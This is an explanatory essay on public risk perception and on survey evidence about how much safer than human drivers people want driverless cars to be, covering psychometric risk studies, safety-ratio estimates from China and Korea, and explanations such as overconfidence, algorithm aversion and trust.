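In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues put Starr's question to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands in Oregon. The participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of each item and others its benefit, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest relative to it. Everyone then judged whether each item was acceptable as it was, should be safer or could be riskier, and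 by what factor. The researchers told them that "Ideally, the risks should be zero", but that an acceptable level was one where more safety was not worth its cost.

In half of their judgments, participants said an item should be safer, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that existing risks are accepted risks. He was partly right about benefits. When participants adjusted each risk to the level they wanted, they allowed somewhat higher risks for more beneficial activities, though the correlations were modest (0.42 for one group and 0.31 for the other).

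Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of these ratings were correlated. For instance, people tended to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many correlated scores with a few underlying ones, reduced the nine scales to two. The first was dread, which combined gut fear, many deaths at once and a high chance that an accident would kill. The second was unfamiliarity, which the researchers called unknown risk. It was high for new hazards with delayed effects that neither scientists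 nor the people exposed fully understood.

In *Rating the Risks*, experts' risk scores followed the number of deaths each year so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing. Lay people's scores followed deaths only loosely. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, although it killed few people in a normal year. When asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. A government study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. So part of what looks like an irrational response to a small risk comes from a higher estimate of the worst case.

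Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread best predicted what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* made this the standard account of why the public and experts disagree about risk.

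### The same questions in 2013

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 items had barely changed, with rank correlations between the two studies of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The nine scales again reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread had become more important and now included whether a risk was voluntary and controllable. Nuclear power had dropped from an extreme on unfamiliarity in 1978 to tenth, while vaccinations had moved up on both factors.

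The link between dread and demands for action replicated less well. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted its risk cut, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained 60% of the differences in perceived risk across the 30 items, but only 21% of the differences in acceptable risk. Participants judged the current risk acceptable in two-thirds of cases, up from 40%. They gave handguns the highest risk score but, on average, set the acceptable level of risk close to the current one.

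The participants were much less content with cars. Those who had judged risks wanted motor vehicles to be almost eight times safer, and those who had judged benefits wanted them almost five times safer. Both groups thought commercial aviation could be slightly riskier than it was, although they dreaded it far more than driving. Perhaps strict regulation had already made flying as safe as they wanted. The individual figures are uncertain. The same participants wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, which a few extreme answers could explain, since one group had 33 people and the other 42. But the result for cars matches the one from 1978, and it means that people's tolerance of road deaths is weak evidence that they approve of the risk.

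The samples also differ, so some of the apparent change over time may come from comparing Oregon civic activists with online workers. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) used a larger sample of 382 people and a list that included newer worries such as fake news. Averaging everyone's answers again produced the factors of dread and unfamiliarity, but individual answers supported the pattern only modestly. The two factors therefore describe how the public as a whole distinguishes hazards better than how any one person does.

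### Good feelings and bad ones

In the 2013 study, an item's perceived risk was unrelated to its perceived benefit, but one group had judged the risks and another the benefits. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had everyone judge both and found a very strong inverse relationship. People who thought an activity was highly beneficial also thought it was safe, even though many useful things, such as surgery, are dangerous.

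One explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it, so whatever they like seems useful and safe. In an experiment by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000, people who were told that a technology was riskier judged it less beneficial, and people who were told that it was more beneficial judged it less risky. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three technologies in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. However, they did not replicate the finding that hearing a technology had few benefits made people think it riskier.

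If this applies to driverless cars, a report of a crash could also make people doubt that the cars would save lives or help blind passengers, though the crash has no bearing on whether blind people can use them. Feelings do seem to affect whether people accept the cars. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in 2019 and found that acceptance of automated cars was linked to people's image of the technology, as well as to how much they knew about it and how risky they thought it was. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it cannot show whether a bad image made people reject the cars or rejecting the cars gave people a bad image of them.

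### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron gave people hypothetical choices like this one, and many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease. This is an example of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. Parents may feel more responsible for a death from a vaccine they chose than for a death from a disease they chose not to vaccinate against.

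Suppose an official is deciding whether to permit a fleet of driverless cars that would prevent 100 deaths a year by human drivers and cause 40 of its own. Refusing the permit would mean 60 more deaths a year. But if the official grants it, newspapers and courts could trace the 40 deaths to that decision, while nobody could name the 100 people the fleet saved. *Risk within Reason* criticizes society for giving too much weight to harm from action and to the risks of new technologies, and for putting too little effort into reducing voluntary risks such as driving.

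Omission bias should affect riders less than it affects officials and companies. Driving to work is as much an action as hailing a robotaxi, so a commuter has no default that seems harmless.

### Passengers and pedestrians

Driverless cars were not among the 30 items in the 1978 and 2013 studies. Comparing the ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave to familiar kinds of transport and to nuclear power suggests roughly where driverless cars might fall. All scores run from 1 to 7.

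| Higher score means | Motor vehicles | Railways | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less voluntary | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| More controllable | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Older and more familiar | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Kills more people at once | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| More dreaded | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

A passenger in a driverless car does not control it, which makes it more like a train than a private car. Sagoff, writing when about 50,000 Americans a year died on the roads, remarked that people went to great lengths to make buses safe but did not bother with seat belts in their own cars. But railways score lower than cars for control and are dreaded no more, so giving up control need not cause dread. Passengers also lose control only if they would otherwise have driven, rather than taken a taxi, for example. Pedestrians never controlled oncoming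 cars, but with a driverless car they can no longer make eye contact with a driver before crossing.

The 2013 data only partly support the idea that lack of control makes a risk seem larger. Across the 30 items, people did dread uncontrollable risks more. But when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, more controllable items were rated riskier, probably because the items included handguns, smoking and firefighting, which are risks people take knowingly. Thirty items are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales with confidence.

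Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to share the street with one, so on Starr's account they should judge its risks far more strictly. They did not choose to share the street with human drivers either, so lack of consent cannot by itself explain a stricter standard for software than for the cars already there. Pedestrians also have less reason to consider the drawbacks of added safety measures. *Risk within Reason* warns of extravagance when the people who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it, and a pedestrian who asks for another year of testing gives up no rides.

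**Novelty and familiarity.** Driverless cars are new to everyone, but some people are more familiar with them than others. A person who takes one to work each week learns how it brakes and where it tends to pause. A pedestrian in the same city sees them only from outside, and most people in the world have never seen one. Familiarity may explain why Park and colleagues found that people who know more are more accepting, although enthusiasts may also take more trouble to learn.

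A robotaxi, like any car, can kill only a few people at a time, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so they can all have the same fault. The San Francisco blackout showed how a whole fleet can run into the same difficulty at once. Slovic and colleagues argue that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what it suggests about future trouble. Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody immediately but badly damaged the whole industry. Unlike a drunk driver's crash, a driverless car's crash may reveal a fault in thousands of other cars, so it is reasonable to take it more seriously until the company has found the cause.

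Driverless cars expose both passengers and pedestrians to a risk that is new and could occur on a large scale. Passengers also give up the control they would have as drivers, and pedestrians have not agreed to the risk. No study cited here has measured how much each of these factors affects people's judgments of driverless cars.

### Culture and trust

Some critics, as Slovic and colleagues summarise them, thought this line of research ignored the social processes that decide which risks a society fears. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that groups pick out the dangers that fit their view of how society should be run, an idea that became known as cultural theory. According to this theory, people who are suspicious of large corporations worry about industrial technology, and people who value free enterprise worry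 more about regulation.

The psychologists' data give cultural theory some support. *Rating the Risks* reports that members of the Active Club, a group of business and professional people, ranked nuclear power only eighth for risk, while the League's members and students ranked it first. Active Club members also ranked pesticides much lower than the other groups did. Yet all the groups gave similar average ratings on the nine scales, so they agreed on what nuclear power was like. Dread and unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain why they disagreed about how dangerous it was. Cultural theory, however, does not explain why the groups agreed so well on the nine scales.

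Harry Otway, who had challenged Starr's curves, and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982 that disputes over risk are really about whether decision-making institutions are legitimate and whether hazards and benefits are fairly shared. Slovic and colleagues answered that knowing how people think about risk cannot settle everything but can still inform policy, and that it can be used to challenge official assumptions as well as support them. If Otway and Thomas are right, some opponents of robotaxis object to a company using public streets for its own profit, and a lower crash rate would not change their minds.

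Trust gives a more testable version of this idea. The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist has argued that people who know little about a technology rely on their trust in those who run and regulate it. Most people cannot inspect driving software, so they would have to judge it this way. The same car with the same crash record could then face stricter demands under one operator than under another, which its dread and unfamiliarity scores would not predict. Liu and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car that was as safe as the average human driver. Lower trust in the self-driving car, rather than greater fear of it, accounted for the students' lower acceptance of its risk. The researchers measured trust in the car's driving and did not ask about the company behind it.

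## How much safer than human drivers do people say automated cars must be?

The answers range from slightly safer to several hundred times safer. More than half the respondents in a British survey said they would use an automated car that was slightly safer than a careful and competent human driver. In an American survey, only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Researchers in China and South Korea estimated that people want automated cars to be four to five times safer than human drivers. Much of this range comes from how the researchers asked the question, though people also differ.

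### From ratings to a ratio

The factor of four to five was inferred from people's answers, not stated by them directly. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) first used this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, with 499 people in China. In 2020 Liu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and added 549 people in South Korea, so the two papers use two samples in total.

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either traffic with human drivers or a future in which driverless cars did all daily transport. Both groups first read the numbers of road deaths and injuries in their own country, the United States and the world. They then rated a list of risks as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". For deaths, the list had eight frequencies, from one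 death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. The researchers counted "easy to accept" and "fully accept" as acceptance.

Acceptance rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the risk fell tenfold, so it forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the frequency. For deaths in South Korea, the fitted lines are:

Human drivers: A = −0.121 ln(f) − 0.891

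Driverless cars: A = −0.096 ln(f) − 0.752

Here A is the share of participants who accept the risk and f is the number of deaths per person per year. Setting A to 0.5 and solving for f gives the risk that half the participants would accept, which is about 1 death per 100,000 people a year with human drivers and 0.22 with driverless cars. The ratio between them is about 4.6. Liu and colleagues calculated this ratio for six acceptance rates and averaged the results.

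| Share of participants accepting the risk of death | Ratio, South Korea | Ratio, China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The mean ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and for damage to property (3.5 in both).

The ratio for deaths rises steadily down the table, so the mean depends on which rows are included. The top three rows alone give a mean of 3.8 in both countries. The two highest Chinese ratios also depend on driverless risks below 1 in 10 million, which is lower than any risk the participants rated. Acceptance falls slowly as risk rises, so a moderate difference in acceptance corresponds to a large difference in required safety. At 1 death per 100,000 people, about 50% of Koreans accepted the risk from human drivers and 35% accepted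 it from driverless cars. That 15-point gap corresponds to the factor of 4.6.

Liu and colleagues then tested the factor directly by asking 120 young Koreans to imagine a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They compared the answers with those of 137 students who had imagined a taxi with a human driver. On a ten-point scale, the two groups rated the risk almost equally acceptable (4.61 and 4.62). Willingness to ride was 5.58 for the driverless taxi and 6.04 for the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. Willingness had been 4.64 when the driverless taxi was only as safe as the average driver. The safer taxi still caused more fear and dread than the taxi with a human driver.

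This supports the idea that extra safety can make up for the absence of a driver, but it is weak evidence that cars must be five times as safe. The researchers tested no other multiple, so three times as safe might have worked just as well. They also compared groups from separate surveys, and the groups were so small that a real difference could easily go undetected.

### Most participants did not accept today's road risk either

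The same method shows what people think of human driving, and that result is at least as important as the ratio.

| Deaths per 100,000 people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Risk from human drivers that half accepted | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Risk from driverless cars that half accepted | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Half of the Korean participants accepted a risk from human drivers only if it was about one-eighth of the real one. In China the figure was about one-ninetieth. Lines fitted to the responses suggest that, at the actual death rates, only 24% of Korean and 14% of Chinese participants found today's risk easy to accept or fully acceptable. They had read their own country's figures a few minutes earlier, so ignorance of the death toll cannot explain this. Yet people in both countries drive, take taxis and cross the street every day.

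Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. The wording could also have contributed. "Hard to accept" counts as a refusal in this method, but many people find road deaths hard to accept and still put up with them.

The list of frequencies may have influenced the answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers, and someone who cannot judge whether 1 in 100,000 is high or low may simply accept the rarer half of the list. The Korean result for human drivers fits this explanation, since 1 in 100,000 is exactly halfway between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million on a logarithmic scale, but the Chinese result does not. Both groups in each country saw the same list, so this problem would affect the ratio between human and driverless cars less than the gaps of eight and 90. The factor of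 eight has some independent support, because Americans surveyed in a 2013 repeat of the 1978 risk study wanted motor vehicles to be roughly five to eight times safer.

The two findings are easy to mix up. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* applies the factor of four to five to a worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 and gives three to five deaths per 100,000 as the acceptable risk for driverless cars. But dividing the actual death rate by the factor gives a level at which driverless cars would be about as acceptable as present traffic, which most participants did not find acceptable. The factor is also too large for this calculation, because at today's death rates the fitted lines give a ratio of about 2.7 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

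### Thresholds on a slider

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly how much safer a car must be, using two samples that the pollster YouGov had chosen to represent the US population. In Study 1, 1,745 people imagined that Uber and Lyft offered either driverless cars or human drivers with a known safety record. They used a slider to set the minimum safety they would need to take the ride, completing a sentence about a car that "at minimum, drove X% more safely than the average human". Zero meant an accident rate equal to the average driver's, and 100 meant no accidents at all. Only 11% of those asked about driverless cars chose 10 or less.

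The number of people willing to ride with a human driver also rose slowly as the driver's safety improved. The driverless car attracted significantly fewer willing riders than the human driver only at high levels of safety (75% and 90% better than average). Many respondents therefore demanded an Uber driver much safer than average, although passengers routinely get into cars with drivers whose crash records they have never seen. It is unclear what the slider measures, but it is stricter than the standard people apply when they take real rides.

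The slider may encourage strict answers. Respondents can choose any value up to 100 without accepting a higher fare or a longer wait, so they have little reason to stop at 10. They also cannot choose a value below zero, though a few people would accept a car slightly less safe than the average human driver, perhaps because they cannot drive.

Shariff and colleagues' second study measured safety by rank among American drivers instead of by the percentage of accidents avoided. Its 896 respondents said what share of those drivers a driverless car or a human driver would have to be safer than before they would accept a ride. Except at the lowest levels, fewer people would ride with a driverless car than with an equally safe human. In the lowest percentile, 19 people would ride in the driverless car and only one would ride with the human. Shariff and colleagues suspect that some people are keen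 enough on the technology to try it whatever its safety record.

A ranking and a percentage reduction can give very different numbers for the same car. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each per decade and a tenth has 11, so the average is two. A car with 1.8 crashes per decade is 10% safer than average but safer than only one of the ten drivers. A car with 0.9 crashes is 55% safer than average and safer than all ten.

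Shariff and colleagues think that many people in Study 1 read the slider as a ranking, since rankings are more familiar. If so, that would change how to interpret the figure of 11%. Someone who refused a car at 10 would have thought it was worse than nine drivers in ten, and refusing such a car does not show an extreme demand for safety.

The wording of Study 2 did not remove the confusion. Its introduction asked how much safer a driverless car would have to be before people would choose to buy one, then gave examples in percentages, and only then presented a ranking of drivers for a ride. One example contained a small error, saying that a car 10% safer than average would lower a lifetime risk of death from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660, when the correct figure is 1 in 667. The label at the top of the scale was a bigger problem. It read "Only if it were 100% safe", whereas the top of a ranking should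 mean safer than every driver in the country. A respondent who moved the slider to the end could have been asking for zero risk or only for a car safer than every driver.

### British surveys and workshops

Much smaller improvements satisfied people in Britain. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports the results, and the table shows how many more people said yes at each improvement in safety.

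| Safety compared with a careful and competent human driver | Willing to use it | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% | 3.7 points |
| As safe | 36.8% | 33.1 points |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% | 19.7 points |
| Much safer | about 75% | about 18 points |

The largest group changed its mind at the point where the car became as safe as a human driver, as the status quo comparison would predict. A second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, found that a promised 10% cut in deaths and serious injuries almost doubled support for widespread introduction, compared with no cut. That is hard to reconcile with the American result for a car that is 10% safer.

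Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, because a careful and competent driver sounds better than an average one. People can also read words such as "slightly" as whatever margin they like. And respondents may not have known how safe human driving is. When DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, 92% guessed too low, and the average guess was 11,402 against an official figure of 29,711. People who underestimate the danger have less reason to want human drivers replaced.

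British law uses "careful and competent" as its benchmark, and the government wanted to know what people take the phrase to mean. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) describes six workshops that DG Cities and a partner firm, Reed Mobility, ran with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants discussed casualty figures, sorted examples of road incidents and could question an expert.

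Most participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant a higher standard, but they disagreed about how high. In Stirling, one non-driver wanted automated cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers were already careful and competent. A non-driver in Norfolk argued that, since the purpose was to reduce deaths, "it's got to be the best". Some rural drivers said that automated vehicles should "make no mistakes", though they conceded that some risk would remain while human drivers were still on the road. A non-driver in Leicester argued that people give human drivers some leniency and ought to give automated cars the same chance.

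The share of participants who called the benchmark reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, which suggests that many of the early doubts were about what its wording meant. The figures do not show that most of the public would agree, because the Department for Transport did not seek a representative sample and the organisers had used a graph to present the benchmark as well above average driving.

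The participants seldom thought in terms of crash rates. They described good driving as anticipating hazards, leaving space for cyclists and staying calm. When they considered particular incidents, they usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Judging each crash this way comes close to demanding zero crashes. When asked afterwards which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human. Surveys that ask how many times safer than humans automated cars must be therefore use a measure that few of these participants would choose.

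### Imagined cars and missing comparisons

Hardly any of these respondents had ridden in a driverless car. Shariff and colleagues call this a notable limitation and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax soon after setting off. The workshop participants likewise expected to want much more proof of safety before the cars arrived than after. Newer surveys have not solved the problem. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers 17 countries and cars that drive themselves in certain conditions, but its sample provides little information about drivers who have used such cars. Its recommendations include measuring behaviour directly and following people over time.

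Riding in an automated car could change how much safer people say it must be. Someone might demand less after a smooth ride, or more if the car brakes hard for a plastic bag.

Another weakness is that researchers often ask only about the automated vehicle. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) criticises earlier studies for measuring how risky people find automated vehicles but rarely asking how risky they find the human drivers around them.

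Liu and colleagues' method produces one curve for human-driven cars and one for driverless cars, but no participant rated both. This avoids the risk that people who rate two options together will try to look consistent and hide a real difference in feeling. But it also means that nobody was asked to choose between the two. If a person calls 1 death per 100,000 from driverless cars "hard to accept", that doesn't show that they would prefer 8.5 deaths per 100,000 from human drivers.

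None of the questions about thresholds mentioned a downside to requiring more safety. A respondent could raise the requirement from twice as safe to ten times as safe without learning how long the improvement would take, or how many people human drivers would kill in the meantime. Respondents who were told this could set much lower thresholds. Their answers could also stay the same, if they do not want the cars at all.

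Researchers also seldom record how sure people are of their answers. Andor (2024), in *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving, Policy Acceptance*, registered an experiment with about 3,000 German households that was meant to measure both the risk people see in automated vehicles and their uncertainty about it. Measuring that uncertainty would help distinguish firm requirements from guesses.

### Zero, a large margin, or safer roads

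Few respondents clearly demanded zero risk. Anyone who did would have refused even the lowest risk that Liu and colleagues listed, 1 death a year per 10 million people. Based on the fitted lines, about 80% of Korean and 62% of Chinese participants would accept driverless cars at that level. So at most a fifth of the Koreans and nearly two-fifths of the Chinese could have wanted zero risk, and about a quarter of the Chinese refused the same risk from human drivers. In Britain, a quarter of the DG Cities sample would not use even a much safer driverless car, but some of them may have refused because they enjoy driving or expect the cars to be expensive.

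The best survey evidence that people want something close to zero risk comes from questions about what should happen after a crash. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) asked 992 of their 4,860 British respondents about this. They reminded respondents that drivers must currently stop and exchange details, and did not say how serious the collision was or who had caused it. Even so, 82% agreed that the self-driving vehicle should be off the road until an investigation was complete, and 69% would let a regulator ban every vehicle of the same type in the meantime. Among Americans asked the same questions, the figures were 72% and 56%. People do not treat human drivers like this after a minor collision. But people who want a ban only until the investigation ends are asking for an explanation, and they may still accept that there will be other crashes.

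The evidence that people want automated cars to be safer than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence for how much safer. In both Asian countries and both American samples, people generally accepted less risk from a driverless car than from a human driver, and in Britain willingness to use the cars kept rising as they went from equally safe to safer than human drivers. But the Asian data give estimates from about 2.5 to almost nine times as safe, depending on the acceptance rate, while "slightly safer" was enough for a majority in Britain. A regulator who required cars to be "five times as safe" because the public wants it would be relying on an average of six rows in a table. Liu and colleagues say their levels of tolerable risk are not ready for use in regulation.

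The largest numbers mostly reflect dissatisfaction with the current risk on the roads. Half of the Koreans accepted a driverless risk only if it was 38 times lower than the actual risk on Korean roads. That figure combines a factor of about 8.5 for the gap between actual human driving and the human driving they would accept with a factor of about 4.6 for the change from a human driver to a machine. In China the total is 376, with a factor of about 90 for dissatisfaction with human driving and only about 4 for the change to a machine. The British participants who rejected the average driver as a benchmark expressed a similar view.

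Most of these respondents wanted something safer than today's cars, plus some extra safety because a machine is driving. Their answers give as little support to the average human driver as to a driverless car that is only equally safe, but the same people accept average drivers every day because there is no safer way to make the trip.

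## Why do people ask more safety of a machine than of a human driver?

People who hear that a driverless car and a human driver are equally safe still tend to prefer the human. Psychologists have proposed several reasons. Drivers overrate their own skill, so a car that is safer than the average driver still seems to them less safe than driving themselves. People may also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, trust software less and fear it more, or resent being harmed by something sold to them as protection. Lower trust has the most direct support. General hostility to machines doesn't fit the evidence well, because people who hear that a car and its driver both made a mistake blame the driver more.

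### Better than average

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers online how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car should be. Most rated themselves safer than average, a pattern psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Most also said a self-driving car would have to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy it, or allow it on public roads.

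The effect can explain the answers about riding and buying, since the car would replace the respondent's own driving. It explains the answer about public roads less well, because most automated cars on the road would replace other people's driving. Someone who claims to be better than most drivers should welcome a car that is merely better than those other drivers.

Americans surveyed by Shariff and colleagues rated their own driving highly. In one sample, the median respondent claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of American drivers. Bonnefon's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* adds that 5% gave themselves 100 out of 100, the score for the best driver in the country. Only half of all drivers can be above the median, so many of these people must be wrong. Bonnefon also reports that 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than average, but this is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because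 a few terrible drivers can raise the average risk enough that most drivers are safer than average.

These self-ratings change how people hear a safety claim. The median respondent in the other sample thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. For every ten accidents that average drivers have, this person expects to have 3.4. A car that is 10% safer than average would have nine, so switching to it would seem to multiply their risk by 2.6. Even with no dislike of machines, they would need a car about three times as safe as the average driver to break even.

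In the surveys, people who rated their own driving higher asked for safer self-driving cars. Part of that link could come from the sliders used to answer, since a person who drags one far to the right may do the same with the next. A larger problem for this explanation is that people who rated themselves higher also demanded more safety of human Uber drivers. The better-than-average effect can therefore explain why people set a high standard, but not why they set a higher one for a machine.

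The effect has some support from research on what people want for others. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a nationally representative study by Agarwal and De Freitas (2024), in which people preferred less automation for themselves than for others. The difference came from how well they thought they drove, not from an expectation that the technology would work differently for other people.

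A low opinion of other drivers does little to make people favour machines. In a Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans said people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier. Respondents who worried more about local driving were slightly more likely to rate artificial intelligence (AI) favourably as a driver compared with humans. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two tendencies almost cancelled out.

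Vanity is not the only reason drivers want a machine to be safer than the average human driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers. Someone who never drives drunk or looks at a phone could be right to think that a car slightly safer than average would be less safe than their own driving. Waymo also compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired, which is closer to the comparison such a person wants.

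### Confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to a machine that performs equally well or better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched a statistical algorithm make predictions, or a human, or both, or neither. They then chose whether to tie their reward to the future predictions of the algorithm or of the human. People who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

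Shariff and colleagues think the same aversion applies to cars. In their third study, they asked 1,925 online workers how safe a human driver or a driverless car would have to be, compared with other American drivers, before they would accept a ride. On average, a human had to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car safer than 79%.

This gap may have a different cause from the aversion in the forecasting studies. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned against the algorithm after watching it make forecasts, but few of the online workers would have seen a driverless car make a mistake. Some had probably read about one, since they answered on 22 May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The gap could also reflect unfamiliarity or a preference for a human driver.

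Watching a driverless car could even have the opposite effect. People who watch an algorithm make forecasts see frequent errors, because nearly every forecast is wrong by some amount. Most robotaxi trips, however, end without a mistake that a passenger would notice. If seeing errors destroys confidence, regular passengers should become more confident until they see a bad error.

Having some control over an algorithm seems to reduce people's aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who could modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the algorithm superior and more likely to use it again. Even slight control was enough. People who dislike giving up control would therefore probably accept a supervised system more readily than a driverless car, even if the supervised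 system drove no better.

### Correcting people's view of their own driving

In their third study, Shariff and colleagues had half of the participants read a short explanation of the better-than-average effect before answering, with physical attractiveness, teaching ability and driving safety as examples. These participants then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of American drivers on average, and the others placed themselves at the 73rd. If people demand very safe cars because they overrate themselves, those who read the explanation should have demanded less safety.

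Participants whose opinion of their own driving fell demanded less of human drivers, but not detectably less of driverless cars. Across the whole sample, participants placed themselves at about the 67th percentile and wanted a human driver at the 68th, which suggests that they want a hired driver about as good as they are. When their opinion of themselves falls, that requirement falls too. They do not seem to set the standard for a car this way. If they had started from their own skill and added 11 points because the driver is a machine, their demand on the car would have fallen about as much as their demand on the human.

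People's ratings of their own driving predict how much safety they demand of cars, but the experiment gives no sign that the ratings cause the demand. A third trait could produce the link. For instance, cautious people might drive carefully, say so in surveys, and demand more safety from any vehicle they get into.

The experiment does not rule out people's high opinion of their own driving as a cause. Participants who had read the explanation still rated themselves well above the middle, and some may have lowered their ratings only to seem modest. The experiment could also have missed a small effect on the safety people asked of automated cars. But the same explanation did change the safety they asked of human drivers. Shariff and colleagues conclude that making people doubt their own driving may not be an effective way to make automated cars more attractive.

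### Trust and fear at equal safety

Liu and colleagues favour trust as the explanation, based on the answers of 292 Chinese students who imagined a taxi ride with a human driver or an equally safe self-driving car. They put the same questions to 273 Korean students. All scales ran from 1 to 10.

| Average rating | China, human driver | China, self-driving | Korea, human driver | Korea, self-driving |
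|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.96 | 6.31 | 3.45 | 6.44 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.19 | 5.14 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 5.44 | 4.71 | 4.57 | 4.01 |

Overrating one's own skill cannot account for most of the Chinese result, because 207 of the 292 students had no driving experience.

Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups can be attributed to a third factor. They divided the gap between the two taxis into a part associated with lower trust, a part associated with greater fear, and a remainder.

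| Gap between self-driving and human-driven taxi | Total | Through trust | Through fear | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the risk, China | −0.74 | −0.48 | +0.23 | −0.49 |
| Acceptance of the risk, Korea | −0.56 | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Willingness to ride, Korea | −1.48 | −0.39 | −1.19 | +0.10 |

In both countries, lower trust goes with lower acceptance of the risk, while fear may explain none of the gap in acceptance. Fear accounts for about 80% of the gap in willingness to ride, however, so a student could think the risk of the trip acceptable and still not want to get in.

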